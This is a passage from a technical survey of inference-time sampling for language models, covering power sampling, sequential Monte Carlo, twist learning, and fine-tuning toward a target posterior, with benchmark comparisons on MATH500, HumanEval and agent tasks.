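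On the same model and test, Power-SMC scored 76.1% and took 1.46 times as long as ordinary sampling, compared with 18.2 times for the Markov chain. It is faster because a graphics processor can generate its 64 responses in parallel. It doesn't save computation, because those responses contain far more tokens in total than the Markov chain generates.

Zhou and colleagues kept the Markov chain but changed where it makes revisions. If the choice to use induction comes at token 10 of a 700-token proof, revisions from uniformly random positions redo that choice about once in 70 attempts, and the rest only rework details. Zhou and colleagues favour positions where the entropy of the next-token distribution has just jumped. When they rewrote MATH500 solutions from such positions, 63% of the rewrites' final answers were distinct, compared with 47% from positions with the smallest jumps. They also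 prove that, in an idealised tree of possible solutions, the number of revisions needed grows with the number of decisions in a solution, not with its length in tokens.

Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, also skip any block in which the model was never uncertain, and try five rewrites at a time. With revisions limited to the current block, their sampler was 3.5 to 8.5 times faster than the original Markov chain on MATH500 and up to 12.6 times faster on HumanEval, using the same software. Their sampler is approximate because it omits a correction for choosing positions unevenly. It was about as accurate as the Markov chain on MATH500, but on HumanEval with Phi-3.5-mini it scored 69.5%, compared with 73.2% for the Markov chain.

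Speeds from separate papers are hard to compare. Zhou and colleagues wrote their own versions of Power-SMC and the rollout method and ran everything in one framework. These are the MATH500 results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| Sampler | Accuracy in its original paper | Accuracy in the common test |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1/4 | 69.0 | 68.3 |
| Markov chain, uniform positions | 74.8 | 73.1 |
| Rollout estimate of ζ | 75.8 | 78.2 |
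| Power-SMC | 76.1 | 78.9 |
| Markov chain, entropy jumps | 79.0 | 79.0 |

The last three are practically tied. Power-SMC took about as long as the two Markov chains in this test, and the rollout method took nearly twice as long, so the test did not reproduce the large speedups reported in the original papers. One likely reason is that the test used vLLM, which is designed to keep the processor busy and so leaves less idle capacity for generating responses in parallel.

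A developer can also do the sampling once, during training. Tomihari and Sato fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on power samples for 500 problems. The new model scored 64.3% on MATH500 with ordinary sampling and 72.2% at temperature 1/4, while power sampling from the original model scored 71.4%. In *Sharpen Without Search*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) train a model on its own weighted responses. One response from the trained model at temperature 1/4 achieved 94% of the gain that a 16-response sampler gives the same model before this training. But neither trained model reproduces the power distribution. The training in *Sharpen Without Search* sharpened next-token probabilities by an exponent between 1.19 and 2.02, depending on a setting, although the target was 4. Sampling at low temperature then sharpened them further.

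Lowering the temperature no longer helps some models that have already been trained with reinforcement learning. Ji and colleagues found that low temperature cut DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL's accuracy on MATH500 from 49.2% to 41.2%, while their sampler raised it to 50.2%. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues also report that low temperature gave no gain on a model trained with verified rewards, while their method gained 4.4 points.

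### Low temperature with the same budget

A power sample takes many times more compute than a low-temperature sample, so comparing one of each favours the power sample. With the same compute, a user could draw several low-temperature responses and keep the one to which the base model assigns the highest probability. Tomihari and Sato tried this with four responses and got 75.6% on MATH500, which is better than a single power sample and probably took less compute.

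Zhou and colleagues ran the test with matched token budgets. For each question, they counted all the tokens their entropy-based sampler generated, including rejected rewrites, and drew low-temperature responses until they had used at least as many. They then kept the response with the highest average log-probability per token.

| Model and test | One response at low temperature | Best of several, equal budget | Entropy-based power sampling |
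|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 69.5 | 74.4 | 78.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 56.5 | 61.0 | 58.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, MATH500 | 77.6 | 74.4 | 80.1 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, HumanEval | 72.3 | 74.7 | 77.8 |

Power sampling did significantly better in three of these four cases, and the difference in the fourth could be due to chance. It also did better on 30 olympiad-style problems with both models. So its advantage on mathematics remains at equal compute, while on programming it depends on the model. But keeping the most likely of several responses is a weak use of that compute. For Qwen3-8B-Base on MATH500, it did worse than taking a single response.

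An experiment on Power-SMC gives a fairer comparison. Azizi and colleagues turned off the copying and dropping of partial responses. The method then generated 64 nearly independent low-temperature responses and chose one at random, weighting each by the product of its local normalisers. This scored 72.6% on MATH500, against 76.2% with copying and dropping. The 3.6-point gain came from redirecting the same amount of computation while the responses were still in progress.

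Majority voting may be the strongest alternative to power sampling on mathematics. Ji and colleagues drew 16 responses per problem and took the most common final answer. This scored 78.9% on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, compared with 75.8% for their power sampler, but it scored lower than the sampler in the other eight combinations of base model and test. Voting counts all solutions with the same final answer together, however they are worded. The power distribution weights each wording separately, so a correct answer with many equally good derivations can end up less likely than a wrong one with a single standard derivation.

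## How do particle methods correct the bias?

A myopic sampler draws some responses too often and others too rarely, and the product of its local normalisers measures the size of this bias for each response. Particle methods generate several responses in parallel, use this product to weight each one so as to correct the bias, and return one at random with probability proportional to its weight. Power-SMC is one such method, and the same algorithm works for any potential.

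### Weighting finished responses

The simplest version, importance sampling, draws N complete responses from a proposal q and gives each the weight

w(y) = p0(y) φ(y) / q(y).

It then picks one of the N with probability proportional to its weight. Any proposal will do, provided it can produce every response that σ can. The average weight also estimates Z, because

E_q[w] = Σ q(y) × p0(y) φ(y) / q(y) = Z.

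If q is a myopic sampler whose step scores multiply to φ, the weight is the product of the local normalisers, Z_1 × … × Z_T.

Take the earlier three-digit strings with exactly one 1, and use masking as the proposal. The weight is then 1/4 for 100 and 1/2 for 010 and 001. If k of the N samples are 100, the probability of picking 100 is

(k/4) / ( k/4 + (N − k)/2 ) = k / (2N − k).

Averaging this over the possible values of k gives the distribution of the output.

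| Samples | Probability of 100 | Probability of 010, and of 001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.417 | 0.292 |
| 4 | 0.373 | 0.313 |
| 10 | 0.349 | 0.326 |
| 100 | 0.335 | 0.333 |

A single sample has the full bias of masking because there is no other weight to compare its weight with. As the number of samples N grows, each probability approaches 1/3, and the error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N.

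Long responses are harder because their weights become very uneven. The usual measure is the effective sample size,

ESS = (Σ w)² / Σ w²,

which is N if all the weights are equal and 1 if a single response has all the weight. Suppose each new token multiplies a response's weight by 0.8 or 1.2 with equal chance. With many samples, the ESS is then about N/50 after 100 tokens and about N/2,500 after 200. Almost all the computation goes into responses that the final draw will hardly ever pick.

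### Resampling during generation

Many of these responses had a low weight long before they were finished. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) therefore compares the weights of partial responses, called particles, during generation. It drops particles with low weights and copies those with high weights.

To do this it needs an intermediate target γ_t, which assigns a non-negative number to every prefix of t tokens. The number is 1 for the empty prefix and must be p0(y)φ(y) for a finished response. In between, the designer is free to choose. When a particle grows from s to sv, the algorithm multiplies its weight by the incremental weight

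γ_t(sv) / ( γ_{t−1}(s) q(v | s) ).

The whole procedure is short:

```
start N particles, each with an empty text s and weight w = 1
for t = 1, 2, … until every particle has finished:
    for each unfinished particle:
        draw a token v from q(· | s)
        w ← w × γ_t(sv) / ( γ_{t−1}(s) q(v | s) )
        s ← sv
    W ← sum of all weights
    if the effective sample size is below a threshold:
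        draw N particles with replacement, each with probability w / W
        set every weight to W / N
return one particle, drawn with probability w / W,
       and W / N as the estimate of Z
```

Without the resampling step, each γ cancels against the next one, and the final weight is p0(y)φ(y)/q(y), as in importance sampling.

The estimate of Z is unbiased for any choice of intermediate targets, because the expected total weight of the particles at a prefix s after t steps is Nγ_t(s). This holds at the start, when N particles of weight 1 share the empty prefix. If it holds for a prefix s after t−1 steps, then on average a share q(v | s) of that weight moves to sv, and the incremental weight turns Nγ_{t−1}(s)q(v | s) into Nγ_t(sv). Resampling leaves the expected value unchanged, because a particle of weight w gets Nw/W copies on average, where W is the total weight of all particles, and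 each copy has weight W/N. At the end, the expected total weight on a response y is Np0(y)φ(y). Summing over all responses and dividing by N gives Z. Zhao and colleagues prove the same result by treating an entire run, including its resampling choices, as one importance sample from a larger space.

The argument requires γ_t to be nonzero for every prefix that could still lead to a good response, because a particle whose weight falls to zero can never regain it. Even though the estimate of Z is unbiased, the returned response is not an exact draw from σ. The last line of the algorithm divides by W, which varies from run to run, so some bias remains with few particles.

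In the three-digit example, every weight is still 1 after the first digit. After the second, the prefix 10 has weight 1/2, while 01 and 00 keep weight 1. The third digit halves all the weights. Resampling after the second digit gives the same probabilities as the table above. Resampling after the first would only add noise, because the weights are all equal at that point.

### Losing variety by copying

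Resampling N particles of equal weight drops each one with probability (1 − 1/N)^N, which is 35% for ten particles. Copies also share all their text up to the point of copying. After several rounds, all N particles may have the same opening with different endings, and the lost openings cannot be recovered. This is why Loula and colleagues resample only when the effective sample size falls below a threshold such as N/3.

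*Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* reduces the loss in another way. Its algorithm makes K copies of each unfinished particle, extends each copy separately, and selects N of the results without replacement. It always keeps the heaviest, draws the rest at random, and adjusts the weights so that the estimate of Z remains unbiased. A cache stores the model's calculations for text that several particles share, so the algorithm needs about as much computation as beam search.

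Unlike SMC, beam search looks for the single most probable response, which tends to be short. A wide beam search on LLaMA-7B, set to continue "The Fed says" using only words of five letters or fewer, returned "no". The model gives this completion a probability of about 1 in 125,000. Each long completion is even less probable, but long completions are far more common as a group, so a sampler that follows the posterior would hardly ever return "no".

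### Weights that arrive too late

The obvious intermediate target is p0(s) multiplied by the step scores so far. For a hard constraint, this is p0(s) if the prefix is still valid and zero otherwise. The final answer is correct with enough particles, but the intermediate targets can be far from the distribution of prefixes under σ.

Ten-digit binary strings with exactly one 1 have six possible five-digit prefixes. The base model gives these prefixes equal probability, so the intermediate target assigns one sixth of its probability to 00000, even though half of all valid strings begin with 00000. Later steps correct this by repeatedly halving the weight of particles that have already used their 1. The correction works only if at least one particle still has the prefix 00000, which masking produces with probability 1/32.

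Step scores can also favour the wrong particles. Suppose a checker scores each half of a response, and φ is the product of the two scores. Responses with opening A score 0.9 and then 0.1, while those with opening B score 0.3 and then 0.9. If the base model writes the two openings equally often, the posterior probability of B is 75%. But if four particles, two with each opening, are resampled halfway using their first scores, each new particle has only a 25% chance of being a B, and there is a 32% chance that all four are A. In that case the second score makes no difference, because it is the same for every particle.

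Many rewards apply only to finished text, so they give no scores for intermediate steps. *Posterior Inference in Sequential Models with Soft Value Guidance* points out that a straightforward step-by-step factorisation of the weights brings in the reward only at the last step. With the base model as the proposal, every weight stays at 1 until then, and SMC is no better than importance sampling.

### Twisted targets

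Twisted SMC brings information about the future into the intermediate targets. Zhao and colleagues set

γ_t(s) = p0(s) ψ(s),

where the twist ψ estimates the look-ahead value. The incremental weight becomes

( p0(v | s) / q(v | s) ) × ψ(sv) / ψ(s),

with φ in place of ψ(sv) at the last token. Because the true potential enters there, a poor twist makes the sampler less efficient but does not change its target.

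The best twist is the look-ahead value ψ*. Since σ(s) = p0(s)ψ*(s)/Z, using ψ* makes the intermediate target match the distribution of prefixes under σ at every step. In the example of the two openings, ψ* is 0.09 for A and 0.27 for B, so resampling favours B, and the chance of losing both B particles falls from 32% to 0.4%. For the ten-digit strings, ψ* is five times as high after 00000 as after any prefix that already contains its 1, which raises the target share of 00000 from one sixth to the correct one half.

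The twist can also improve the proposal. If the sampler draws tokens from the base model, the weights and the copying have to do all the steering. The twist-induced proposal steers the draw as well:

q(v | s) = p0(v | s) ψ(sv) / Σ_v p0(v | s) ψ(sv).

The incremental weight is then

Σ_v p0(v | s) ψ(sv) / ψ(s),

which is the same whichever token the sampler draws. Zhao and colleagues prove that no other proposal gives the one-step weight a lower variance. With ψ = ψ*, the recursion for the look-ahead value makes the numerator equal to the denominator at each step after the first, so every particle ends with weight Z and a single one is enough.

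Per-token reweighting is the twist-induced proposal with one particle and no correction. For a mask, ψ is 1 for valid prefixes and 0 for the rest. For a reward-guided decoder with score U, ψ is exp(U/β). Such a decoder already computes the sum in the numerator to renormalise, then discards it. Keeping the sum would not change the output, because a single particle is always returned, whatever its weight.

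Running several particles and keeping those sums is enough to correct Controlled Decoding in the earlier example, where token A always earns 0.5, token B earns 1 or 0, and the decoder picks B half the time instead of 98.7%. At β = 0.1, the incremental weight at the next token is 1 after A and ½(exp(5) + exp(−5)) ≈ 74 after B. Ten particles weighted in this way return B about 98% of the time. (A decoder that scores only the k most probable tokens can't be corrected fully, since it never draws the others.)

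Zhao and colleagues compared using a twist only in the weights with using it in the proposal. To test methods for finding undesirable outputs, they sampled stories from a small model that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic. Such stories were rare. Rejection sampling could take hundreds of thousands of attempts, and importance sampling from the base model generally produced none. SMC with a learned twist only in the weights came close to exact samples, but only with many particles. Using the same twist in the proposal reduced the number of particles needed by orders of magnitude, and resampling then made no visible difference.

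### Checking the text so far

The twist-induced proposal needs a score for every token in the vocabulary. A grammar can supply these scores, but running a program on 50,000 candidate continuations at every step is impractical. Practical systems differ mainly in what they use as the twist ψ and whether they use it in the proposal or only in the weights.

In the 2023 paper on SMC steering, ψ depends only on the tokens generated so far. To enforce a word-length limit, the sampler can draw from the base model and drop any particle that breaks the limit, or it can mask tokens that would break it and weight each particle by its local normalisers. Both versions have the same posterior but need different numbers of particles. The paper compares two such versions on a task that combines two prompts. Drawing each token from the product of both prompts' probabilities did better than drawing from one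 prompt and weighting by the other.

Loula and colleagues apply grammars as masks in the proposal and put slower checks in the weights, so the system runs the slower checks once per particle instead of once per candidate token. These checks include running an unfinished program to see whether it crashes, simulating a plan, and confirming that a database column belongs to the table in the query. For Python, the system extends each particle by a whole line before resampling, because comparing programs that have stopped in the middle of different statements is less informative.

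The components were tested with ten particles on four tasks. The first column of results shows ordinary masking, and each later column adds one component. The molecule scores measure drug-likeness on a scale from 0 to 1, and the other scores are accuracies.

| Task | Masking | Adding weights | Adding slow checks | Adding resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stating a planning goal | 0.086 | 0.083 | 0.257 | 0.419 |
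| Designing molecules | 0.189 | 0.228 | 0.404 | 0.577 |
| Data-science code (no mask) | 0.213 | not applicable | 0.346 | 0.407 |
| SQL queries | 0.559 | 0.597 | 0.618 | 0.620 |

The weights correct the bias of masking, but on these tasks they add at most about four points. Loula and colleagues suggest that the bias may be less severe here than in ordinary prose. The slow checks and resampling help far more, except for SQL. On three of the tasks, five particles with resampling also did at least as well as 50 without it. The slow checks rarely added more than about 30 milliseconds per token.

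Even a fast check takes time when applied to the whole vocabulary. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin and LeBrun, 2025) uses rejection sampling within each step, so the system checks only the tokens it draws. This leaves the local normaliser Z_t unknown, but SMC can use a random estimate in its place, because the proof that the estimate of Z is unbiased depends only on expected weights. One crude estimate is to draw an extra token and record 1 if it is allowed and 0 if it isn't, which averages to Z_t.

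Lipkin and LeBrun report that their method needs orders of magnitude fewer constraint checks than masking and is more accurate than existing methods, even with fewer particles and smaller models. The number of checks grows with the KL divergence between the constrained and unconstrained distributions, so the method runs faster with stronger models, which break the constraint less often.

All these systems treat a prefix as good if nothing has gone wrong yet. Dang and colleagues instead use their hidden Markov model to estimate the probability that the prefix will end in a valid response. On function calls in JSON, a proposal based on this estimate scored 70.5% with four particles, while masking scored 69.7% with 16. But the largest hidden Markov model took about nine times as long as masking, so using a quarter of the particles probably saved no computation.

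### Process rewards and short rollouts

Reasoning problems have no grammar to separate good prefixes from bad ones, but a process reward model, a network trained to score the steps of an unfinished solution, can be used instead. *Rollout Roulette* (2025) extends N partial solutions with the base model, scores each with a process reward model, and resamples in proportion to the exponential of the score. One variant repeats the procedure several times. It picks one solution from the previous round as a reference and includes it in the resampling with N − 1 new ones, so a good solution can survive from round to round.

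Twisted SMC weights each step by the ratio of the new score to the old one, so the intermediate scores cancel by the end. *Rollout Roulette* instead uses the full score of the prefix at every step, so its target is p0 multiplied by the exponentials of all the intermediate scores, not just the last. If the score measures the whole solution so far, a strong opening raises a particle's weight again at each later step.

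*Sampling for Quality* (Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combines reward scores with a look-ahead that needs no training. Its sampler extends 16 particles at temperature 1/4, in blocks of 64 tokens for code and 512 for mathematics. The weights come from unit tests and a syntax check for code, and from a process reward model for mathematics. After resampling, the sampler tries to rewrite the last block of duplicates with low rewards. It decides whether to accept each rewrite by estimating the look-ahead value of the old and new versions from two short continuations of each. This Metropolis–Hastings step restores some of the variety that copying removes.

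The table shows the percentage of problems solved by the full method and by SMC with the same rewards but no lookahead or rewriting.

| Model and test | Rewards only | With look-ahead and rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 78.7 | 87.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 75.0 | 85.4 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, HumanEval | 62.8 | 78.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 75.6 | 78.2 |
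| DeepSeek-Math-7B, MATH500 | 51.6 | 60.4 |

HumanEval marks answers by unit tests, and the reward also runs unit tests, so comparing these scores with those of samplers that cannot run tests reveals little about the sampling. The two columns of the table use the same reward, so comparing them is fairer, although the full method generates more text. In a separate test on 82 HumanEval problems, Markovic-Voronov and colleagues varied the number of particles from 2 to 128. SMC with rewards only stopped improving at 73%, while the full method reached 94% at about 144,000 tokens per problem, so extra text alone does not explain the difference.

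The distribution that the full method samples from is less clear. Its resampling stage targets the low-temperature sampling distribution multiplied by the rewards, while its rewriting stage targets the power distribution multiplied by the rewards. Because these targets differ, adding particles does not bring the output closer to a single known posterior.

### Agents behind an API

The twist-induced proposal also needs the model's next-token probabilities, which companies often do not provide. Hwang and colleagues use the closed model itself as the proposal, so only weighting and resampling steer the output. Their particles are 15 parallel attempts at a task, such as finding a product in an online shop, and each step is a whole action instead of a token. A smaller open model, trained on past attempts, estimates the expected future reward, as in Controlled Decoding, instead of the soft value.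 The method resamples only at steps chosen by cross-validation.

At the end, Hwang and colleagues keep the attempt with the highest reward instead of drawing one by weight. Best-of-15 applies the same rule to 15 independent attempts, so the comparison isolates the effect of dropping and copying attempts along the way. The tasks are online shopping (WebShop), simulated science experiments (SciWorld) and crafting objects in a game (TextCraft).

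| Agent model and task | Best-of-15 | SMC with 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B, WebShop | 0.562 | 0.625 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, WebShop | 0.403 | 0.488 |
| GPT-5.1, WebShop | 0.519 | 0.543 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SciWorld | 0.311 | 0.347 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, SciWorld | 0.616 | 0.673 |
| GPT-5.1, SciWorld | 0.533 | 0.597 |
| Llama-3.2-11B, TextCraft | 0.296 | 0.543 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, TextCraft | 0.728 | 0.852 |
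| GPT-5.1, TextCraft | 0.889 | 0.790 |

SMC does better in eight of the nine rows. When Hwang and colleagues used an untrained model to rate the attempts, the results were sometimes better than best-of-15 and sometimes worse. With a trained value model, 15 attempts generally matched best-of-20. SMC also beat GRPO training of the same 3-billion-parameter model on SciWorld, but only with 25 attempts per task.

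The exception is GPT-5.1 on TextCraft, where SMC lost ten points. Hwang and colleagues suspect that the model's attempts were too short and too similar to train the value model well, and that SMC therefore sometimes dropped promising ones. Copying also has a disadvantage when the model is already strong. Best-of-15 needs only one success in 15 independent attempts, and each copy replaces an independent attempt with one that shares another attempt's history, including any mistake the value model missed.

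## How is look-ahead learned, and how close to the posterior does it get?

A particle method needs fewer particles when its twist is closer to the look-ahead value ψ*. A parser can sometimes supply a reasonable twist, but no ready-made tool predicts how likely an unfinished story is to end badly. Computing the best twist is generally intractable, as *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) points out, so designers write an approximation by hand or learn one.

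A sampler could also estimate ψ* by having the base model finish each prefix several times and averaging φ, but it would have to repeat this at every step of every response. Training a network to estimate ψ* moves most of that computation ahead of generation, which statisticians call amortised inference. *Contrastive Distribution Matching for Amortized Sequential Monte Carlo in Discrete Diffusion* (2026) does this for discrete diffusion models, which refine noisy text in steps instead of writing from left to right. Averaging over more samples gave better results there but took proportionally longer, so the method trains a network to predict the twist in one pass.

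### Four ways to train a twist

FUDGE, which Yang and Klein introduced in 2021, treats the problem as classification. The base model finishes a prefix s to give a response y, whose potential φ(y) must lie between 0 and 1. The loss is the usual one for predicting a yes-or-no outcome:

−[ φ(y) log ψ(s) + (1 − φ(y)) log(1 − ψ(s)) ].

Averaged over many completions, the loss is lowest when ψ(s) equals the average of φ, which is ψ*(s). The prefixes can come from anywhere, but the completions must come from the base model. Squared error between φ(y) and ψ(s) has the same optimum, but squared error between their logarithms is lowest when log ψ(s) equals the average of log φ. That average is the expected reward divided by β, which is the quantity Controlled Decoding uses.

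Another method enforces the recursion that links a prefix's look-ahead value to the values one token later. For an unfinished prefix, the loss is

( log Σ_v p0(v | s) ψ(sv) − log ψ(s) )²,

and for a finished response it is (log φ(y) − log ψ(y))². This is a soft Bellman loss, since log ψ* is the soft value divided by β. Training treats the first term as a fixed target and adjusts only ψ(s). Zhao and colleagues show that the difference inside the brackets is the log of a particle's incremental weight under the twist-induced proposal, so driving the loss to zero makes the weights constant. The prefixes can again come from anywhere, and the unfinished ones need no completions. But the true potential enters only at the last token. Every earlier prefix learns from the network's own estimate for the next step, so an error near the end can spread backwards.

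SIXO, from Lawson and colleagues (2022), trains a classifier to tell prefixes of target samples from prefixes of base-model samples. At each length, it minimises

−E_σ[ log( ψ(s) / (1 + ψ(s)) ) ] − E_p0[ log( 1 / (1 + ψ(s)) ) ].

With equal numbers of prefixes from the target and the base model, the best possible estimate of the odds that a prefix s came from the target is σ(s)/p0(s), which equals ψ*(s)/Z. In the three-digit example with exactly one 1, the target starts with 0 two thirds of the time and the base model half the time, so the odds are 4/3 for the prefix 0 and 2/3 for the prefix 1. Multiplying by Z = 3/8 gives the look-ahead values 1/2 and 1/4. The sampler doesn't need Z, because the same factor applies to every prefix of a given length.

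Contrastive twist learning (CTL), which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2024, matches whole distributions of prefixes. Let σ_t be the distribution of the first t tokens under the posterior, and let π_t be the distribution proportional to p0(s)ψ(s). The loss is

KL(σ_1 ‖ π_1) + … + KL(σ_T ‖ π_T),

and the gradient step at length t follows

E_σt[ ∇ log ψ(s) ] − E_πt[ ∇ log ψ(s) ].

Each step raises the twist on prefixes from the target and lowers it on prefixes to which the twisted model currently assigns high probability. The two terms cancel when π_t matches σ_t. Sampling from π_t is difficult, so CTL approximates the second term with importance weights, whereas SIXO can use base-model samples. Zhao and colleagues chose this direction of the KL because it heavily penalises a twist that is far too low on a prefix with good endings. A particle method would drop such a prefix early and could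 not recover it.

The network can be small. Zhao and colleagues kept the base model fixed and added a three-layer network on top, which takes little extra computation and generally worked well. A single linear layer did worse. For some tasks they trained a separate transformer, which about doubled the time of a forward pass.

### Where the good examples come from

SIXO and CTL both need samples from σ to train the twist, but the twist is supposed to help produce those samples. If good responses are not too rare, rejection sampling can supply the training samples. This may be slow, but the trained twist makes later sampling much faster.

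For some tasks, exact posterior samples take no extra work. In infilling, for example, the model has to write a passage that leads into a given ending. To get training data, we can sample a text from the base model and treat its last ten tokens as the given ending. The text before them is then an exact posterior sample for that ending. We can't choose the ending this way, but one network can take the ending as an input and learn from thousands of different endings.

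Otherwise, CTL draws responses with its current twist and weights them by the true potential. This fails when good responses are very rare. Suppose one response in 100,000 meets a hard constraint and each training step draws 1,000 responses from an untrained sampler. About 99% of steps contain no success, so in those steps every weight is zero and CTL learns nothing. FUDGE gets 1,000 labels of 0, from which it learns that success is unlikely but not which prefixes make it more likely.

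A graded potential avoids this because it gives even bad responses some score and better ones a higher score. For this reason, Zhao and colleagues compared their methods using a classifier's probability that a text is toxic, rather than a pass-or-fail threshold.

### Fine-tuning the policy instead

Developers can also build the look-ahead into the language model by fine-tuning it into a policy q that produces good responses without a separate twist. The two main approaches minimise the KL divergence between q and the posterior in opposite directions.

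PPO with the usual KL penalty maximises the objective J and so minimises KL(q ‖ σ). It draws responses from the current policy, raises the probability of those that score better than expected, and lowers the probability of the rest. It needs neither samples from σ nor the value of Z.

Distributional policy gradient (DPG) minimises KL(σ ‖ q). Since σ is fixed, this is equivalent to maximising the average log q(y) over samples from σ, which is ordinary supervised training on those samples. When there are no samples from σ, DPG draws responses from q and reweights them by importance sampling, which doesn't require Z either. Korbak shows that RLHF is a special case of this kind of distribution matching, and that a technique from reinforcement learning can reduce the noise in DPG's gradients.

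Minimizing KL(q ‖ σ) and minimizing KL(σ ‖ q) would both give q = σ if the policy q could represent σ and training were perfect. When the policy is too limited, the two objectives lead to different errors. Suppose σ gives probability 1/2 each to the strings 00 and 11, but the policy has to choose its two digits independently. KL(q ‖ σ) is lowest when the policy always writes 00 or always writes 11, so its output is always valid but it never produces one of the two strings. KL(σ ‖ q) is lowest when the policy chooses each digit uniformly at random, which covers both strings but makes half of the output invalid. The minimum is log 2 in both cases. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) describes the same trade-off for language models trained with a verifier.

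In practice, PPO can also drop good responses because it learns only from its own samples. Once the policy has nearly stopped producing some kind of good response, training rarely brings it back. DPG has the same problem when it relies on its own samples, but unlike standard PPO, it can learn from exact target samples when they exist.

### Is a model that writes one token at a time myopic?

The posterior σ has its own next-token probabilities, and a model that had learned them exactly would not need particles or backtracking. A decoder is myopic if its scores ignore how the response may end, regardless of how many tokens it generates at a time.

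Training can give a policy look-ahead because the reward for a finished response affects the probability of every token in it. In the three-digit example, responses that start with 1 fail more often than responses that start with 0, so PPO lowers the probability of starting with 1 towards the correct value of one third.

Look-ahead is hard to learn because a fine-tuned network has to predict the effect of all possible endings in a single pass. Exact look-ahead is #P-hard for some grammars, so we should expect the network to only approximate it for hard targets.

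### Measuring distance from a posterior that nobody can compute

For a policy q whose probabilities we can calculate, the two KL divergences are

KL(q ‖ σ) = E_q[ log( q(y) / (p0(y)φ(y)) ) ] + log Z,

KL(σ ‖ q) = E_σ[ log( p0(y)φ(y) / q(y) ) ] − log Z.

Estimating the first average requires only samples from q, while the second requires samples from σ. The only other unknown is log Z, which is the same for every method, so two policies can be compared on the same divergence without knowing it. Measuring how far either policy is from σ does require log Z.

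Importance sampling and SMC both give an unbiased estimate Ẑ of Z. The average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average, so

E[ log Ẑ ] ≤ log Z.

This lower bound can be misleading. If a sampler almost never reaches half of the target's probability mass, most runs will give an estimate near Z/2. The lower bound is then about 0.69 too low, and you can't detect the error from those runs.

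An exact sample from σ provides a check. Suppose we draw K responses, one from σ and the others from q, and put the exact one in a random position. Compared with drawing all K from q, the probability of getting a particular set changes by the factor

(1/K) Σ_k σ(y_k)/q(y_k) = Ẑ/Z.

This makes sets with a high estimate more likely, and the new average of log Ẑ satisfies

E_q[ (Ẑ/Z) log Ẑ ] ≥ log Z.

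The inequality holds because x log x is convex and Ẑ/Z averages to 1. So the same calculation gives a lower bound without the exact sample and an upper bound with it. If q misses half the target, the exact sample will come from the missing half about half the time. Its weight will then be very large, and the upper bound will be far above the lower one.

For three-digit strings with masking as the proposal, log Z is −0.981. The lower and upper bounds are −1.040 and −0.924 with one sample, and −0.986 and −0.975 with ten.

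Zhao and colleagues extend the upper bound to SMC by keeping the exact sample's prefix through every round of resampling. They also prove that the gap between the bounds limits SMC's own error. The two KL divergences between the target and the distribution of the response SMC returns add up to no more than this gap.

One exact sample is enough to estimate the upper bound, but the guarantee holds only on average over such samples. For some targets, no exact samples are available. When Zhao and colleagues sharpened the target by raising the toxicity classifier's probability to the tenth power, they could no longer draw exact samples and so had no upper bound.

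### Twists and policies compared in 2024

With these bounds, Zhao and colleagues compared the four twist losses, PPO and DPG on three tasks:

- **Toxic stories:** a 33-million-parameter model trained on children's stories writes 20 tokens, and φ is a classifier's probability that they are toxic.
- **One-star reviews:** GPT-2 Medium continues "I bought this" for ten tokens, and φ is a classifier's probability of a one-star rating.
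- **Infilling:** the story model writes 15 tokens that must lead into ten given ones.

The table gives KL(q ‖ σ) and then KL(σ ‖ q), in nats. For the twists, q is the distribution of a single draw from the twist-induced proposal, without correction by particles.

| Method | Toxic stories | One-star reviews | Infilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| FUDGE | 3.24 / 2.00 | 1.01 / 0.77 | 60.93 / 19.85 |
| Soft Bellman | 1.52 / 1.42 | 0.94 / 0.81 | 31.35 / 14.96 |
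| SIXO | 1.71 / 1.98 | 0.73 / 0.59 | 20.34 / 7.43 |
| CTL | 1.11 / 1.07 | 0.55 / 0.47 | 23.93 / 8.87 |
| PPO | 0.98 / 1.32 | 1.04 / 0.87 | 19.37 / 14.07 |
| DPG | 1.09 / 1.12 | 0.72 / 0.57 | 13.27 / 4.90 |

On toxic stories, PPO has the lowest KL(q ‖ σ), the divergence it minimises, but does worse than CTL and DPG on KL(σ ‖ q). We would expect this if PPO drops parts of the target. CTL and DPG are practically tied on this task, but on reviews CTL is best in both directions.

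DPG is clearly best on infilling, where exact target samples were available for training. CTL had them too, but it also had to draw several approximate samples from its own twisted distribution for each ending, so with the same batch size it trained on fewer endings.

FUDGE's loss is lowest at ψ*, so a wrong optimum does not explain its poor results. It learned much more slowly, even in an easier version of infilling with two tokens to write and one given, where its KL(q ‖ σ) was 2.62, compared with 0.16 for DPG.

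Even the better results are not very close to the posterior. By Pinsker's inequality, a KL of 1.07 guarantees only that the total variation is below about 0.73. The infilling errors are also easy to see in the text. Before an ending that begins "others and make them feel safe", CTL's passage finished with "Mia liked to", which leaves out a verb, while DPG's finished with "Mia loved to help", which fits.

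Exact samples also improved most methods on the other two tasks. In a separate test on toxic stories with equal numbers of training samples, they reduced DPG's KL(σ ‖ q) from 2.48 to 1.50 and CTL's from 3.22 to 2.68. CTL did not benefit on reviews. Rejection sampling took much longer to produce the exact samples, so Zhao and colleagues recommend DPG when exact samples are available and CTL when they are not.

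A good policy does not necessarily provide a good twist. In these experiments, DPG multiplied the base model's next-token probabilities by learned scores and renormalised. Doubling the scores of every token that can follow a given prefix leaves the probabilities unchanged, so training does not determine the scale of the scores. But the scale matters in SMC, which compares particles with different prefixes. Zhao and colleagues found that resampling with DPG's scores could make the bounds on log Z worse.

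### Larger models and rarer targets

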